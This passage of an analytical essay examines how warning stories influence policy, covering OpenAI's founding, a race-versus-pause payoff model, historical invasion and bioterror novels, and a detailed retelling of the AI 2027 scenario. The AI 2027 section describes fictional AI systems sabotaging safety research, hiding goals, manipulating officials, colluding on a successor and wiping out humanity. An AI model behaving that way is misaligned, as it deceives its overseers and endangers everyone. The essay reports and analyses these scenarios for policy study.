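On May 25 Altman emailed Elon Musk. He had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not," according to the text of the email in Tom's Hardware. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first." Google had bought DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory in London, the year before. Altman asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI," a reference to the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. Musk thought the idea was worth a conversation,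 and in December they and several others announced OpenAI as a nonprofit.

Altman didn't mention Bostrom in this email, so we can only infer the book's part in the decision from his praise of it three months earlier. In February 2023 he gave more explicit credit to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who had warned for years that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He said Yudkowsky had interested many of those working on AGI in the subject, helped DeepMind get funded and been "critical in the decision to start openai." Altman was teasing a critic, and suggested that Yudkowsky might someday deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

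Musk has told the story differently. In April 2026, during his lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, he testified that OpenAI existed because Google co-founder Larry Page had called him a "specieist," someone who favors humans over digital life. Fortune (2026) reports that he said this happened at a 2015 meeting, where he worried that Page was not taking the risks seriously. Both men had a motive when they gave their accounts, since Musk was trying to win a lawsuit and Altman was trying to needle a critic. Altman's email of May 2015 is better evidence than either recollection because he wrote it before there was a company to defend.

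Musk also feared what DeepMind would do if it kept control of AI. In February 2016 he told a colleague that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy." The following year another OpenAI founder, Ilya Sutskever, told Musk that he shared Musk's concern that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, "could create an AGI dictatorship." (Tom's Hardware attributes these words to Musk, but the exhibit in Tech Emails begins "You are concerned.") Sutskever then objected to giving Musk enough control over OpenAI to become a dictator himself.

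### The founders' case and the critics' reply

The founders argued that OpenAI would make AI safer. In an interview at the launch, which Elektor's *OpenAI* quotes, Altman said that everyone should have access to AI, and not "a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human." Greg Brockman, another founder, wrote in an email a few months later that many AI agents of about equal ability could keep any one bad actor in check. If someone was going to build powerful AI anyway, a nonprofit that took safety seriously and shared the benefits seemed better than a company that might do neither.

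Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee, made a similar defense after the company's board fired and then reinstated Altman in November 2023. Achiam (2023) wrote that Altman's record on safety was "far from perfect" but much better than the next most likely outcomes. He disclosed that he stood to gain financially from the company, and said he had strongly opposed commercializing AI in 2019.

Other laboratories have used the same reasoning. Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers focused on safety should be among the leaders.

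Within weeks of OpenAI's launch, critics attacked its plan to share AI. In January 2016 a correspondent told Musk that open-sourcing AI might increase the risk to the world, and pointed him to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. Sutskever told his colleagues that the objection was that if AI could improve very suddenly, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of computing power build the unsafe kind. He answered that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to succeeding, and that it need not share the science as long as everyone benefited from the results. Musk agreed. To meet the objection, they gave up part of the original safety case, since a laboratory that keeps its best methods to itself does less to prevent a single entity from getting far ahead.

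Yudkowsky's objection is broader. He thinks OpenAI's launch destroyed a spirit of cooperation that had begun to grow among AI researchers, by turning attention to who would own the technology. On this view, the belief that someone else will build AI anyway is partly self-fulfilling, because everyone who acts on it gives the next founder more reason to believe it. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later started his own AI company, xAI.

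OpenAI has also used the argument when much less was at stake. In an October 2022 email, Altman proposed to the board that OpenAI release a language model that could run on an ordinary computer, "before Stability or someone else does." He thought this would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new projects to get funding. Simon Willison published the email on his weblog in July 2026. Altman may have thought that having fewer competitors would make the race safer, but any company would like its rivals to have trouble raising money.

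The founders were right that DeepMind would have continued without them. Their critics also have some evidence that OpenAI sped up AI development, since Google hurried to announce its own chatbot after ChatGPT succeeded in late 2022. Nobody can say how careful Google would have been without that pressure.

### The payoff argument: an illustration

A simple calculation shows when it makes sense to respond to a danger by building the dangerous thing first. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates of any real risk.

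Suppose two sides can build powerful AI. One side values safe AI at 1 if it leads and at *b*, a number between 0 and 1, if its rival leads. It values an AI takeover at 0. If it races, its chance of leading is *w* and the takeover risk is pR. If it pauses while the rival carries on, the takeover risk is pA.

Someone who races avoids takeover with probability 1 − pR. They then lead with probability *w* and get 1, or else the rival leads and they get *b*. Racing is therefore worth

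(1 − pR)(w + (1 − w)b).

Pausing alone lets the rival lead, so it is worth

(1 − pA)b.

Suppose that b = 0.2, w = 0.7, pR = 0.4 and pA = 0.3. Suppose also that a joint pause reduces the takeover risk to 0.1, because it gives both sides time for safety work, and that it leaves each side an even chance of leading.

| Choice | Takeover risk | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 0.4 | 0.6 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2) | 0.456 |
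| Pausing alone | 0.3 | 0.7 × 0.2 | 0.14 |
| Joint pause | 0.1 | 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) | 0.54 |

Given these beliefs, racing is worth more than three times as much as pausing alone, even though it makes takeover more likely. A joint pause is better than either, so someone who holds these beliefs could ask for a treaty and race until they got one without contradicting themselves.

A high enough risk from racing reverses the result. With pR = 0.9 and pA still 0.3, racing is worth 0.1 × 0.76 = 0.076, so pausing alone is better, at 0.14. This happens only when pR exceeds about 0.82.

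Now suppose that takeover is equally likely whether or not one's own side pauses. Write p for the common value of pR and pA, and let it be below 1. The value of racing minus the value of pausing alone is

(1 − p)(w + (1 − w)b) − (1 − p)b = (1 − p)w(1 − b).

All three factors on the right are positive when *p* is below 1, *w* is above 0 and *b* is below 1. Racing is then better than pausing alone for any positive chance of leading. Even if takeover is 99 percent likely, racing is still better, though by very little.

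A warning story may convince its readers that AI will probably take over no matter who builds it, and still give them no reason to pause alone. To have one, they would need to believe that racing itself adds a good deal to the danger, or that a rival's safe AI would be nearly as good as their own. If *b* were 0.8 in the example, racing would be worth 0.564 and pausing alone 0.56, almost a tie. If *b* were 0, pausing alone would be worth nothing, and racing would be better unless takeover were certain. Szilard must have put *b* close to 0 in 1939, when the rival was Hitler.

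The case for a joint pause depends heavily on trust. If a rival's cheating would leave one's own side no better off than pausing alone, then with the numbers in the table, a joint pause beats racing only when one is at least 79 percent sure that the rival will comply. Szilard could not even get Joliot, who was on his side, to delay a publication. After the war, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities. According to one of the studies in Hatz's review, the Soviet Union rejected it because it looked like an attempt to lock in American dominance. Inspections that make cheating easier to detect would therefore do more for a joint pause than another frightening takeover story.

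### What the illustration omits

The calculation treats the takeover risks as fixed, though they depend on how fast each side goes and how much it spends on safety. A side with a comfortable lead could use some of it to make its systems safer before continuing, as happens in one of the two endings of *AI 2027*. A pause by one side might also persuade the other to slow down, or give researchers time to find out how large the risk is. The calculation leaves out these possibilities, which probably makes a one-sided pause look worse than it is. It also leaves out sabotage and war, which could make racing more dangerous.

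It also assumes that everyone on one's own side wants the same thing. In 2015, Altman and Musk both wanted someone to get ahead of Google, but each later ran a company that competed with the other's. A government might win a race and then use AI against its own citizens, who would not value that outcome at 1. The people who estimate *w*, *b* and the risks are often the ones who want to build, so they may overestimate their own chances and think too badly of their rivals.

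Finally, OpenAI did not yet exist in 2015, so Altman was choosing whether to add a competitor, not whether to race or pause. If a new competitor makes everyone else hurry, it raises the takeover risk for all of them, and the formula for racing has to include that increase.

Published models of technology races let the risk vary. Bostrom worked on one with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman in 2013, before OpenAI existed. They gave the outcomes the same values, 1 for winning safely, 0 for disaster and something in between for a rival's safe success, but let each team choose how much safety to give up for speed. They found that more teams and greater enmity between them can each increase the danger. So can better information about other teams' abilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind may cut its precautions to catch up.

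Stafford and colleagues (2022), whose model Hatz summarizes, combined the fear that drives a nuclear arms race with the uncertainty and first-mover advantages of a patent race. They found that spending on safety can increase the risk, because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. They also found that races between closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. In the illustration, by contrast, a lower takeover risk always makes things better, and the risk is the same whether the race is close or one-sided.

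Both models give some support to OpenAI's critics, since a new laboratory that nearly catches the leader could add to the danger even if its founders started it for safety. The founders could reply that the models assume no team in the race is by temperament much more careful than another, and that they started OpenAI because they expected to be more careful than the others.

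## What decides which way a warning is taken

Szilard and OpenAI's founders took warnings about a technology as reasons to build it, and Congress responded to a novel about workers by passing food law. Other warning stories have led to roughly what their writers wanted. The clearest examples are British stories about a German invasion and an American thriller about a man-made plague, all by writers who wanted stronger defenses.

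### Invasion stories

George Chesney, an army engineer, published *The Battle of Dorking* in *Blackwood's Magazine* in May 1871, the month the Franco-Prussian War ended in a German victory. In the story, an old man tells his grandchildren how Britain lost its empire. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Battle of Dorking*, a country that is plainly Germany destroys the Royal Navy with secret "fatal engines," lands an army and wins at Dorking, in Surrey. A sixpenny edition that June sold over 80,000 copies.

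Chesney wanted a better army more than a costlier one. In a passage quoted in a Deakin University online exhibit, his narrator recalls that the army "cost enough, and more than enough, to give us a proper defence." It lacked organization because Britain's rulers trusted the fleet and the Channel and kept putting off reform. He also remembers a feeble reform scheme that failed when the parties fought over it. Chesney's first readers would have recognized this, because the war secretary, Edward Cardwell, was already reforming the army and had a bill before Parliament to stop officers from buying their commissions.

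That practice ended the same year and other reforms followed, so Chesney got something like what he wanted, but there is little sign that his story caused these changes. Prime Minister William Gladstone attacked the story in a speech that September as the kind of alarmism that leads to more public spending.

William Le Queux, a popular novelist, wrote *The Invasion of 1910* (1906) with the help of Lord Roberts, a retired field marshal who was campaigning for compulsory military training. The *Daily Mail* serialized it, but Britain did not introduce conscription until 1916, during the First World War. Le Queux's warnings about spies had more success. His *Spies of the Kaiser* (1909) tells stories of German agents who steal naval secrets and prepare an invasion. In October 1909 the government set up the Secret Service Bureau, which later became MI5 and MI6.

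Routledge's description of its modern edition of *Spies of the Kaiser* claims that the book "played a major part in the formation of MI5." A publisher has an obvious reason to say so, but some evidence supports the claim. According to The Independent's *Early secret agents*, a subcommittee of the Committee of Imperial Defence met in secret on March 30, 1909, to consider foreign espionage. Its first witness was Colonel James Edmonds, whose job was to uncover foreign spies. Edmonds was a friend of Le Queux, and some of the sightings he described seem to have come from the novelist and his readers.

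Worry about Germany had reached senior politicians before then. Hiley's *The Failure of British Espionage against Germany, 1907–1914* describes how a group led by the military correspondent of *The Times* visited the opposition leader, Arthur Balfour, in June 1907 to seek his support for an official inquiry into a possible German attack. Le Queux probably helped to turn a general fear of invasion into a fear of spies, which a small secret office could do something about. Germany had a few naval agents in Britain, but nothing like the network he described, so he got his remedy for a mostly imaginary danger.

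### The Cobra Event

Richard Preston, a *New Yorker* writer known for a nonfiction book about Ebola, published his novel *The Cobra Event* in November 1997. In it, a deranged scientist tests an engineered virus on people in New York and Washington. The virus combines features of smallpox, the common cold and an insect virus, and its victims gnaw off their own lips and fingers. C. J. Peters, a leading virologist at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), said there was "no way in hell it would work," according to MIT Technology Review's *Science-Fiction Policy* (1998).

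President Clinton took the novel more seriously. Wright (2006), in *Terrorists and biological weapons*, reports that the gene-sequencing entrepreneur Craig Venter recommended it to him at a private gathering in late December 1997, after Clinton asked him whether terrorists could combine smallpox with another deadly virus. Clinton read the book and urged officials and members of Congress to do the same. Liptak, in *Pathogen induced collapse*, retells a story from the book *Germs* in which Clinton took the deputy defense secretary, John Hamre, into the Oval Office to ask whether the plot was plausible. Hamre said it was "theoretically plausible."

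On April 10, 1998, Clinton met scientists and cabinet members to discuss biological attack. He held the meeting "as a result of having read" the novel, according to the terrorism scholar Martha Crenshaw, whom Time quotes in a history of the national medical stockpile. In May he announced a civilian stockpile of medicines and vaccines. By November, MIT Technology Review reported, the administration had requested $300 million to start stockpiling antibiotics, expand vaccine research and train local authorities.

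Preston had asked for much the same thing. In a radio interview on March 9, excerpted in the Center for Security Policy's *The Dangers of Genetically Engineered Bioweapons* (1998), he complained that the country had no three-ton stockpile of antibiotics and no system for getting drugs to people after an attack. He was talking about anthrax, which is caused by a bacterium. The weapon in his novel is a virus, and antibiotics don't work on viruses.

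The president plainly used the book, but it is harder to say how much difference it made. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Bad Medicine for Biological Terror* (2000) dates the administration's push for biodefense to the novel's arrival on Clinton's reading list. Clinton gave it a smaller part. In Public Papers of the Presidents' *Interview With Judith Miller and William J. Broad* (1999), he mentioned it only after citing the World Trade Center bombing, the nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway, the Oklahoma City bombing and the Soviet weapons programs, and said he had been asking his staff to think about such threats "for a long, long time." He may have played the book down, since a president would rather not seem to have got a policy from a thriller.

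The proposals were older than the novel. In August 1996 the biologist Joshua Lederberg argued in a medical journal that germ weapons could kill as many people as nuclear weapons, and that medical preparation could save many of the victims. In October 1997, a month before the novel came out, a Defense Department advisory panel that included Lederberg recommended adding $1 billion to the department's chemical and biological defense program.

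Some advocates of biodefense had also helped Preston with the book. Wright names Richard Danzig, a former Pentagon official who helped Preston gain access to the government and offered literary suggestions, and Frank Young, a federal emergency-preparedness official. Young then moderated the April meeting, and Venter and Lederberg took part, according to the National Library of Medicine's *White House Roundtable on Biological Warfare Preparation* (1998). The president had therefore read a vivid version of what these people already believed, and he asked some of them for advice about it.

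Skeptics inside the government had less influence. In September 1997 GAO, Congress's auditor, reported that intelligence agencies still expected terrorists to prefer bombs, because germs were harder to turn into weapons and had unpredictable effects. Paul Pillar, deputy director of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, thought the emphasis on exotic weapons "skewed priorities" and took money from measures that might save more lives.

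Critics later objected that biodefense could itself cause an outbreak. Research on dangerous germs takes place in high-containment laboratories, and each new one is another place where a germ could escape or a worker could steal it. Rhodes (2007), in *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories*, told Congress that these laboratories were proliferating in response to new diseases and the threat of bioterrorism. In 2008 the CDC had 1,362 registered laboratories at Biosafety Level 3, the second-highest level, and The Scientist noted that no single agency oversaw the expansion. A 2009 GAO report illustrated the risks with four incidents. Miller, Engelberg and Broad (2001), in *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits*, revealed that secret research begun under Clinton imitated the main steps a terrorist would take to build a germ arsenal, and that some officials thought it tested the limits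 of the treaty banning such weapons.

Preston does not deserve most of the blame for this. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* traces the recent growth to the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. The FBI concluded in 2010 that a scientist at the Army's biodefense laboratory had sent them. He died before any trial, but if the FBI was right, a biodefense scientist carried out the attack that did most to expand biodefense.

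### The cases side by side

The table leaves out Bostrom's *Superintelligence* because it is nonfiction. It includes the books by Wells and Young for comparison, though no official is known to have based a policy on either.

| Work | Harm shown | Remedy asked for | Proposal already in circulation | Body able to act | Policy that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Battle of Dorking* (1871) | Germany defeats a badly organized army | Army reform | Cardwell's reforms | War Office, Parliament | Reforms continued |
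| *The Jungle* (1906) | Packers exploit workers and sell filthy meat | Socialism; then also federal inspectors | Pure food bills; existing inspection of live animals and carcasses | Congress, Department of Agriculture | Food and meat inspection laws |
| *The Invasion of 1910* (1906) | Germany invades | Compulsory military training | Lord Roberts's campaign | Parliament | None until the war |
| *Spies of the Kaiser* (1909) | German spies prepare an invasion | Action against spies | Official inquiry into invasion | Committee of Imperial Defence | Secret Service Bureau |
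| *The World Set Free* (1914) | Atomic war destroys cities | World government | No bomb project before 1939 | US government | Atomic bomb, partly through Szilard |
| *Animal Farm* (1945) | Revolutionary leaders become tyrants | Socialism without the "Soviet myth" | Anticommunist propaganda | CIA | Film with a new ending |
| *The Rise of the Meritocracy* (1958) | The clever become a smug ruling class | Equal respect for many qualities | Selective schooling | British government | None traced to the book |
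| *WarGames* (1983) | A computer controls missiles; a boy breaks in | People in charge of launching | Revision of a 1977 directive | White House, NSA, Congress | Computer security rules |
| *The Day After* (1983) | Nuclear war kills ordinary Americans | No more talk of surviving one | Nuclear freeze; new missiles in Europe | White House, NATO | New missiles in Europe |
| *The Cobra Event* (1997) | A scientist releases an engineered virus | Drug stockpile and delivery system | Lederberg's biodefense plans | White House, Congress | Stockpile, research and training |

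People in power more readily grant a request that adds to their power. Chesney, Preston and, in his spy book, Le Queux all asked a government to make itself stronger, while Sinclair wanted owners to lose their factories and Wells wanted nations to give up much of their independence. *The Invasion of 1910* shows that adding to the state's power is not always enough. The compulsory training it called for would also have strengthened the state, but it would have taken months of every young man's life.

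### Five explanations

Fear for oneself seems to explain what readers remember better than it explains what governments do. Officials may respond to whichever harm people can most easily imagine happening to themselves, which would fit the meat in *The Jungle* and the plague in *The Cobra Event*, but not *WarGames*. Officials acted on the film's computer break-in, although few people in 1983 owned a computer that anyone could break into, and a nuclear war would have killed much of the audience.

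The political scientist John Kingdon gave a different account in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described three processes that run largely independently. People come to see a condition as a problem. Specialists work out proposals, often years before anyone else is interested. Elections, changes of government and shifts in the public mood make politicians more or less willing to act. Major change is most likely when a recognized problem, a workable proposal and a favorable political moment coincide, which Kingdon called a "policy window." The window may close quickly, so there is rarely time to design something new. Instead, someone who already has a proposal presents it as the solution to whatever problem has just caught people's attention.

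Lederberg's part in the events of 1998 fits Kingdon's account very well. The account also explains why a story can lead to a policy its author never considered, since the author supplies the problem and somebody else supplies the proposal. But almost any problem has several proposals waiting. When *The Day After* was broadcast, the House of Representatives had already passed a nuclear freeze resolution and the freeze had a national movement behind it, yet the missiles still went to Europe. The political moment did not favor a freeze while Reagan was president, as Kingdon could point out, but that means the existence of a proposal did not decide the outcome.

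A third possibility is that the agency responding to a warning defines the problem by its own duties. Reagan's question about *WarGames* went to a former NSA analyst, who treated it as a question about computers, and Edmonds, a spy hunter, told his committee about spies. *The Jungle* counts against this explanation, because Roosevelt's investigators were a labor commissioner and a former settlement worker, but they proposed laws about meat. They seem to have fitted their recommendations to what Congress could do rather than to their own jobs.

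Organized interests can also shape a remedy, as the meatpackers did when they got the Treasury to pay for inspection. Norton Zinder, a molecular biologist, suspected something similar in biodefense, telling MIT Technology Review that its promoters, including Defense Department experts looking for funds, were "making a living out of scaring people." What followed Le Queux's two books is evidence against this explanation. Lord Roberts had an organized campaign for compulsory training and did not get it, while the Secret Service Bureau was created without any comparable public campaign. Edmonds's department wanted the Bureau, but if every government office counts as an interest group, this explanation is hard to distinguish from the one about agencies.

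Finally, readers may see their existing views confirmed in the story. LaMarre, Landreville and Beam (2009), in *The Irony of Satire*, looked for this effect in viewers of Stephen Colbert, a comedian who played a conservative commentator and rarely stepped out of the part. They showed 332 students at a Midwestern university a three-minute clip of him interviewing the liberal radio host Amy Goodman about the Iraq War. He told her that conservatives were right and liberals wrong.

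More conservative students were more likely to think Colbert was only pretending to joke and meant what he said. Their score on an index made from three five-point questions was 0.377 higher for each step toward the conservative end of a seven-point scale. Liberals more often took the performance as satire, but the two sides found him about equally funny. LaMarre and colleagues compare this with a 1974 study of *All in the Family*, a comedy that mocked a bigot named Archie Bunker. Viewers who shared Bunker's politics thought he was expressing legitimate opinions.

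The effect was fairly small. Political ideology explained about 6 percent of the variation in how sincere the students thought Colbert was, after controlling for factors such as sex, party and how often they watched the show. All of them saw the same clip, so the study can't show whether a clearer one would have produced more agreement. Colbert's deadpan manner also makes him an unusual case. The closest match in the table is *The Rise of the Meritocracy*, with its smug narrator, whereas viewers of *The Day After* could tell that it opposed nuclear war.

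*WarGames* is also a counterexample here. Reagan had strong views on missiles but no known opinion on computer security, and the film led him to ask a question he did not know the answer to. Prior views probably matter most when a reader already has a policy to defend.

### Limits of the comparison

Ten works are too few to separate five explanations that often predict the same outcome. The works are also not a fair sample, because people remember most of them for the policy that followed. Thousands of other warnings had no effect, and many of those might also have had a ready proposal and a willing agency.

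The reasons one warning has an effect and another doesn't are hard to separate. In 1870 Alfred Bate Richards privately published *The Invasion of England*, which had no effect, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction. Chesney wrote on the same subject a year later and caused a sensation. But his story also appeared in a well-known magazine, soon after a German victory, and he was probably the more talented writer. There is no way to test which of these differences mattered.

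What goes in each column also depends on knowing the outcome, since a proposal that was "already in circulation" is easy to find once one knows which proposal won. Predictions about a new story are a better test because one can write them down before the policy appears.

### Predictions for a story about AI takeover

If officials respond to the harm that readers feel most personally, they will act on something in the story that readers already worry about, such as losing their jobs or a cyberattack that cuts off their electricity, rather than on the takeover itself, which no one has experienced.

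In Kingdon's account, the result depends on which policies specialists have already drafted when people become alarmed. Governments already know how to fund research, restrict exports and guard secrets. An agreement to limit AI development would need a way to measure what each developer is doing and inspectors whom rival countries would admit. Unless someone has worked out these details beforehand, governments will probably choose the familiar measures.

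If agencies define problems by their duties, how a warning is taken depends largely on which agency gets the story first. A defense ministry would look for an enemy's weapon in it, an intelligence service for stolen software, and a consumer regulator for an unsafe product. None of them is responsible for deciding whether anyone should build such a system.

If organized interests shape the remedy, AI companies will behave much as the meatpackers did. They will accept testing and licensing, preferably at public expense and on terms smaller rivals find hard to meet, but will fight any limit on what they may build.

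If readers keep their prior views, the same story will persuade people who fear China that their country must build advanced AI first, and people who distrust AI companies that someone must stop them. People who think the danger is hype will call the story advertising. An author could make these readings harder by stating plainly, outside the story, what they want done. That would help with readers who are unsure what the author meant, but Reagan knew that *The Day After* was meant as an argument against his policy, and he used it to defend that policy anyway.

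## AI 2027: what it says, how it was read, and its authors' reply

On April 3, 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and three colleagues published *AI 2027*, a long story about AI takeover, on the web. *AI 2027* follows a fictional American company month by month as it builds machines far more intelligent than people. It has two endings, and in one everybody dies. Within seven weeks, JD Vance, the US vice president, had told an interviewer that he had read it.

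The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. His co-authors are Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander, the blogger whose essay a correspondent had recommended to Elon Musk in 2016. Alexander rewrote the others' material to make it livelier. The five presented the story as a forecast and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people. They picked 2027 because they thought it was the single most likely year for AGI, though their median dates were somewhat later.

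### The story up to the vote

The company, OpenBrain, is racing American competitors and DeepCent, a Chinese company. It uses its AI systems mainly to speed up its own research, so each system helps build a better one. By January 2027, a system called Agent-2 can triple the pace at which OpenBrain improves its algorithms. The company keeps Agent-2 private but shows it to the government. Officials care most about its skill at hacking, and AI rises from fifth to second place on the administration's list of priorities. So AI 2027 also predicts that a defense department that sees a powerful AI will think of it as a weapon.

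In February, Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in under two hours, with an insider's help, by copying about 4 percent of it from each of some 25 servers. The President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage, and both countries move forces around Taiwan. The theft also brings military and intelligence personnel onto OpenBrain's security team. By summer, new security rules require a clearance for anyone who works on the company's models and push out some employees who sympathize with AI safety, because they might become whistleblowers.

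By August the White House is planning in case things get much worse. It considers seizing other American companies' data centers and giving them to OpenBrain, and it asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centers. A much smaller group of officials works on what to do if an AI escapes control. Diplomats think about an arms control treaty, but the administration would rather increase the American lead. China has good reason to want a treaty, since it has a tenth of the world's computing power and American companies have 70 percent. It approaches American diplomats without success.

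In September OpenBrain builds Agent-4, which is misaligned. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks. A small part rewarded honesty, but outside a narrow range of checkable claims, OpenBrain could not tell honest answers from answers that looked honest. Agent-4 develops a drive to keep doing research and gaining influence, with no concern for what people want. It plans to design its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of following OpenBrain's rules.

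The company finds two kinds of evidence against Agent-4. When an older system adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some safety research, as if Agent-4 had been using part of its intelligence to spoil the work. Tools for reading its internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover when its tasks don't involve them. Both findings worry the safety team, but either could be a false alarm, so the team has no proof.

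Someone leaks the team's memo to *The New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign governments, including China's, demand a pause. The White House sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain. The safety researchers ask the committee to stop all use of Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind, so slowing down would give up America's lead. At this point, readers can choose an ending on the website.

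### The two endings

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, and the warning signs go away. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which gains officials' trust by giving them better advice than any human could. Late in 2027, China is three months behind, and its researchers have convinced its leader that misalignment is a real danger. He offers "unprecedented concessions" in return for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he agrees.

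In 2028 Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons, while the Chinese systems tell Beijing the same about the United States. To keep up, each government gives its AI more factories and weapons. In 2029 the two countries agree to replace both AIs with a single one that is supposed to care about both peoples, but the AIs design it for their own purposes. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen engineered diseases that kill almost everyone, and drones hunt down the survivors.

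In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain goes back to a less capable system. The President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the five trailing American projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. Outside researchers join the company, and it switches to systems that reason in readable text so that people can catch a bad plan as it forms. OpenBrain loses a few months and most of its lead as a result. By April 2028 it has an AI far more intelligent than any person and, as far as anyone can tell, loyal.

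China does not pause in this version. DeepCent suspects that its own AI is misaligned but cannot slow down without falling further behind. The Chinese government settles for a quick fix, which fails. Meanwhile, American cyberattacks slow Chinese progress by 40 percent. OpenBrain's AI then offers the President three strategies: do nothing and let China get ahead, race until America can crush China, or make a deal. He chooses to race, a strategy AI 2027 calls "We win, they lose," after a phrase of the investor Marc Andreessen. The Chinese AI secretly offers to betray its own government, and the two AIs work out a treaty that both countries accept. The American AI gets rights to most of the resources in space. Later, the Chinese AI helps protesters overthrow the Communist Party.

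### Reasons to race and reasons to stop

A reader who wants America to race can find plenty of support in this plot. China steals the American system. OpenBrain eventually makes its AI safe, while China's is misaligned in both endings. The better ending also requires the government to concentrate American computing power in one company, and the President sets out to win and succeeds.

The strongest support for racing comes from the slowdown ending, where OpenBrain can be careful because it starts with a lead and has far more computing power than DeepCent. An official could reasonably conclude that the country should build up its lead now by restricting chip exports and guarding its models, so that it can give up some of that lead for safety later. That policy is compatible with slowing down when the danger appears, but until then it looks much the same as racing.

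The case for restraint is more prominent. In the race ending, the AI kills Americans and Chinese alike, and the authors wrote this ending first because it seemed most plausible to them. Fear of China also makes the takeover easier at nearly every step. It is why the committee decides to keep using Agent-4 and why the generals hand over their weapons. In his own summary, *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander describes an arms race that "motivates both countries to cut corners on safety." China, which carried out the February theft, is asking for a pause by November, and the United States refuses. The scenario therefore gives a careful reader no grounds for concluding that China would never agree to stop.

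But neither ending shows the two governments slowing down together while people are still in charge. They sign only treaties that their AIs have designed. By the earlier payoff argument, the story gives a country that is ahead a good reason to slow down for a few months, but gives a country that is behind almost none.

### What the authors said they wanted

AI 2027 says in the introduction to its web version that it "is not a recommendation or exhortation" and that its authors' goal is accuracy. A footnote adds that some people mix prediction with recommendation, hoping the prediction will fulfil itself. The authors deny doing this and write that "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass."

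In a box just before the endings, *AI 2027* warns readers not to take the slowdown ending as a plan. The authors do not endorse many of the choices in either branch, though they think slowing down is a better choice than racing. They promise policy recommendations in later work that will be "quite different from what is depicted here."

*AI 2027* therefore gave a warning but proposed very little in response. The authors wanted people to slow down when an AI showed signs of working against them, and to talk about how to reach a better future. An official who read the story in April 2025 would have learned what they feared, but very little about what they wanted the government to do. In Kingdon's terms, they had described a problem and left the proposal for later.

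### Vance's answer

Vance was in Rome for the new pope's inaugural Mass when he spoke with Ross Douthat, a columnist who hosts a podcast for *The New York Times*. Douthat writes in *JD Vance on his faith and Trump's most controversial policies* that they met at the American embassy to the Vatican and began with Catholicism and politics, which led to immigration and the courts. AI was one of several topics they discussed.

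A few days earlier, on May 15, the newspaper had published Douthat's long conversation with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025). Vance told Douthat, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," and added that he had not listened to the episode. He did not name *AI 2027*, but he very likely meant it.

Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. As he began to explain why he was asking, he mentioned "the arms race component" that Vance had already described. "I don't know," Vance replied. "That's a good question." He said part of the difficulty was whether China would pause if America did. If it did not, he asked, would Americans be "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."?

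This was softer than the position he had taken in public that February. At an international summit in Paris, Vance had said he was there to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. He had also promised to protect American AI from theft. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *Emergency blog post*, hoped this signaled bipartisan agreement on security, which he thought might have more staying power than safety. So before *AI 2027* came out, Vance was already receptive to the part of its plot in which China steals the American system.

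The story may have contributed to the change between February and May. But a speech to foreign governments is a different occasion from a conversation with a sympathetic columnist, and nobody in Paris had asked him what he would do if an AI got out of control. He might have given Douthat the same answer in February. His worry about China is even harder to trace to *AI 2027*, because he had already brought up the arms race before a pause was mentioned, as Douthat's question shows.

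Neither ending of *AI 2027* has the outcome Vance feared, in which people live under an AI that the Chinese government controls. In the race ending the AIs kill everyone, and in the slowdown ending China's AI betrays its own government. His remark does resemble an argument in the story that a pause could hand China "control over the future." OpenBrain's leaders find that argument persuasive, and in the race ending it wins the vote and leads to extinction. If Vance got his answer from *AI 2027*, he got it from the characters who make the fatal mistake. More likely he already held the view, since American officials had been saying similar things about China for years.

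In the story, the vice president runs for president in 2028 on the administration's record of stopping OpenBrain from building a dangerous superintelligence, and by September he is five points ahead. Vance, who holds the same office, might have noticed that voters in the story reward caution, but he did not bring it up in the exchange about a pause.

Vance said he had read a paper, but he did not use it to reach, justify or draft a policy, so this was not uptake as defined earlier. His answer shows that a very senior official read the story within weeks and thought first of China when asked about a pause, but it does not show that officials have turned *AI 2027* against its authors' wishes.

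His later remarks don't help much either. According to Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026), he told Air Force Academy graduates that "decisions over life and death must be made by humans and not machines." That is closer to the lesson Lasker wanted people to take from *WarGames* than to anything in *AI 2027*, and a government could follow it while still racing to develop AI as fast as it liked.

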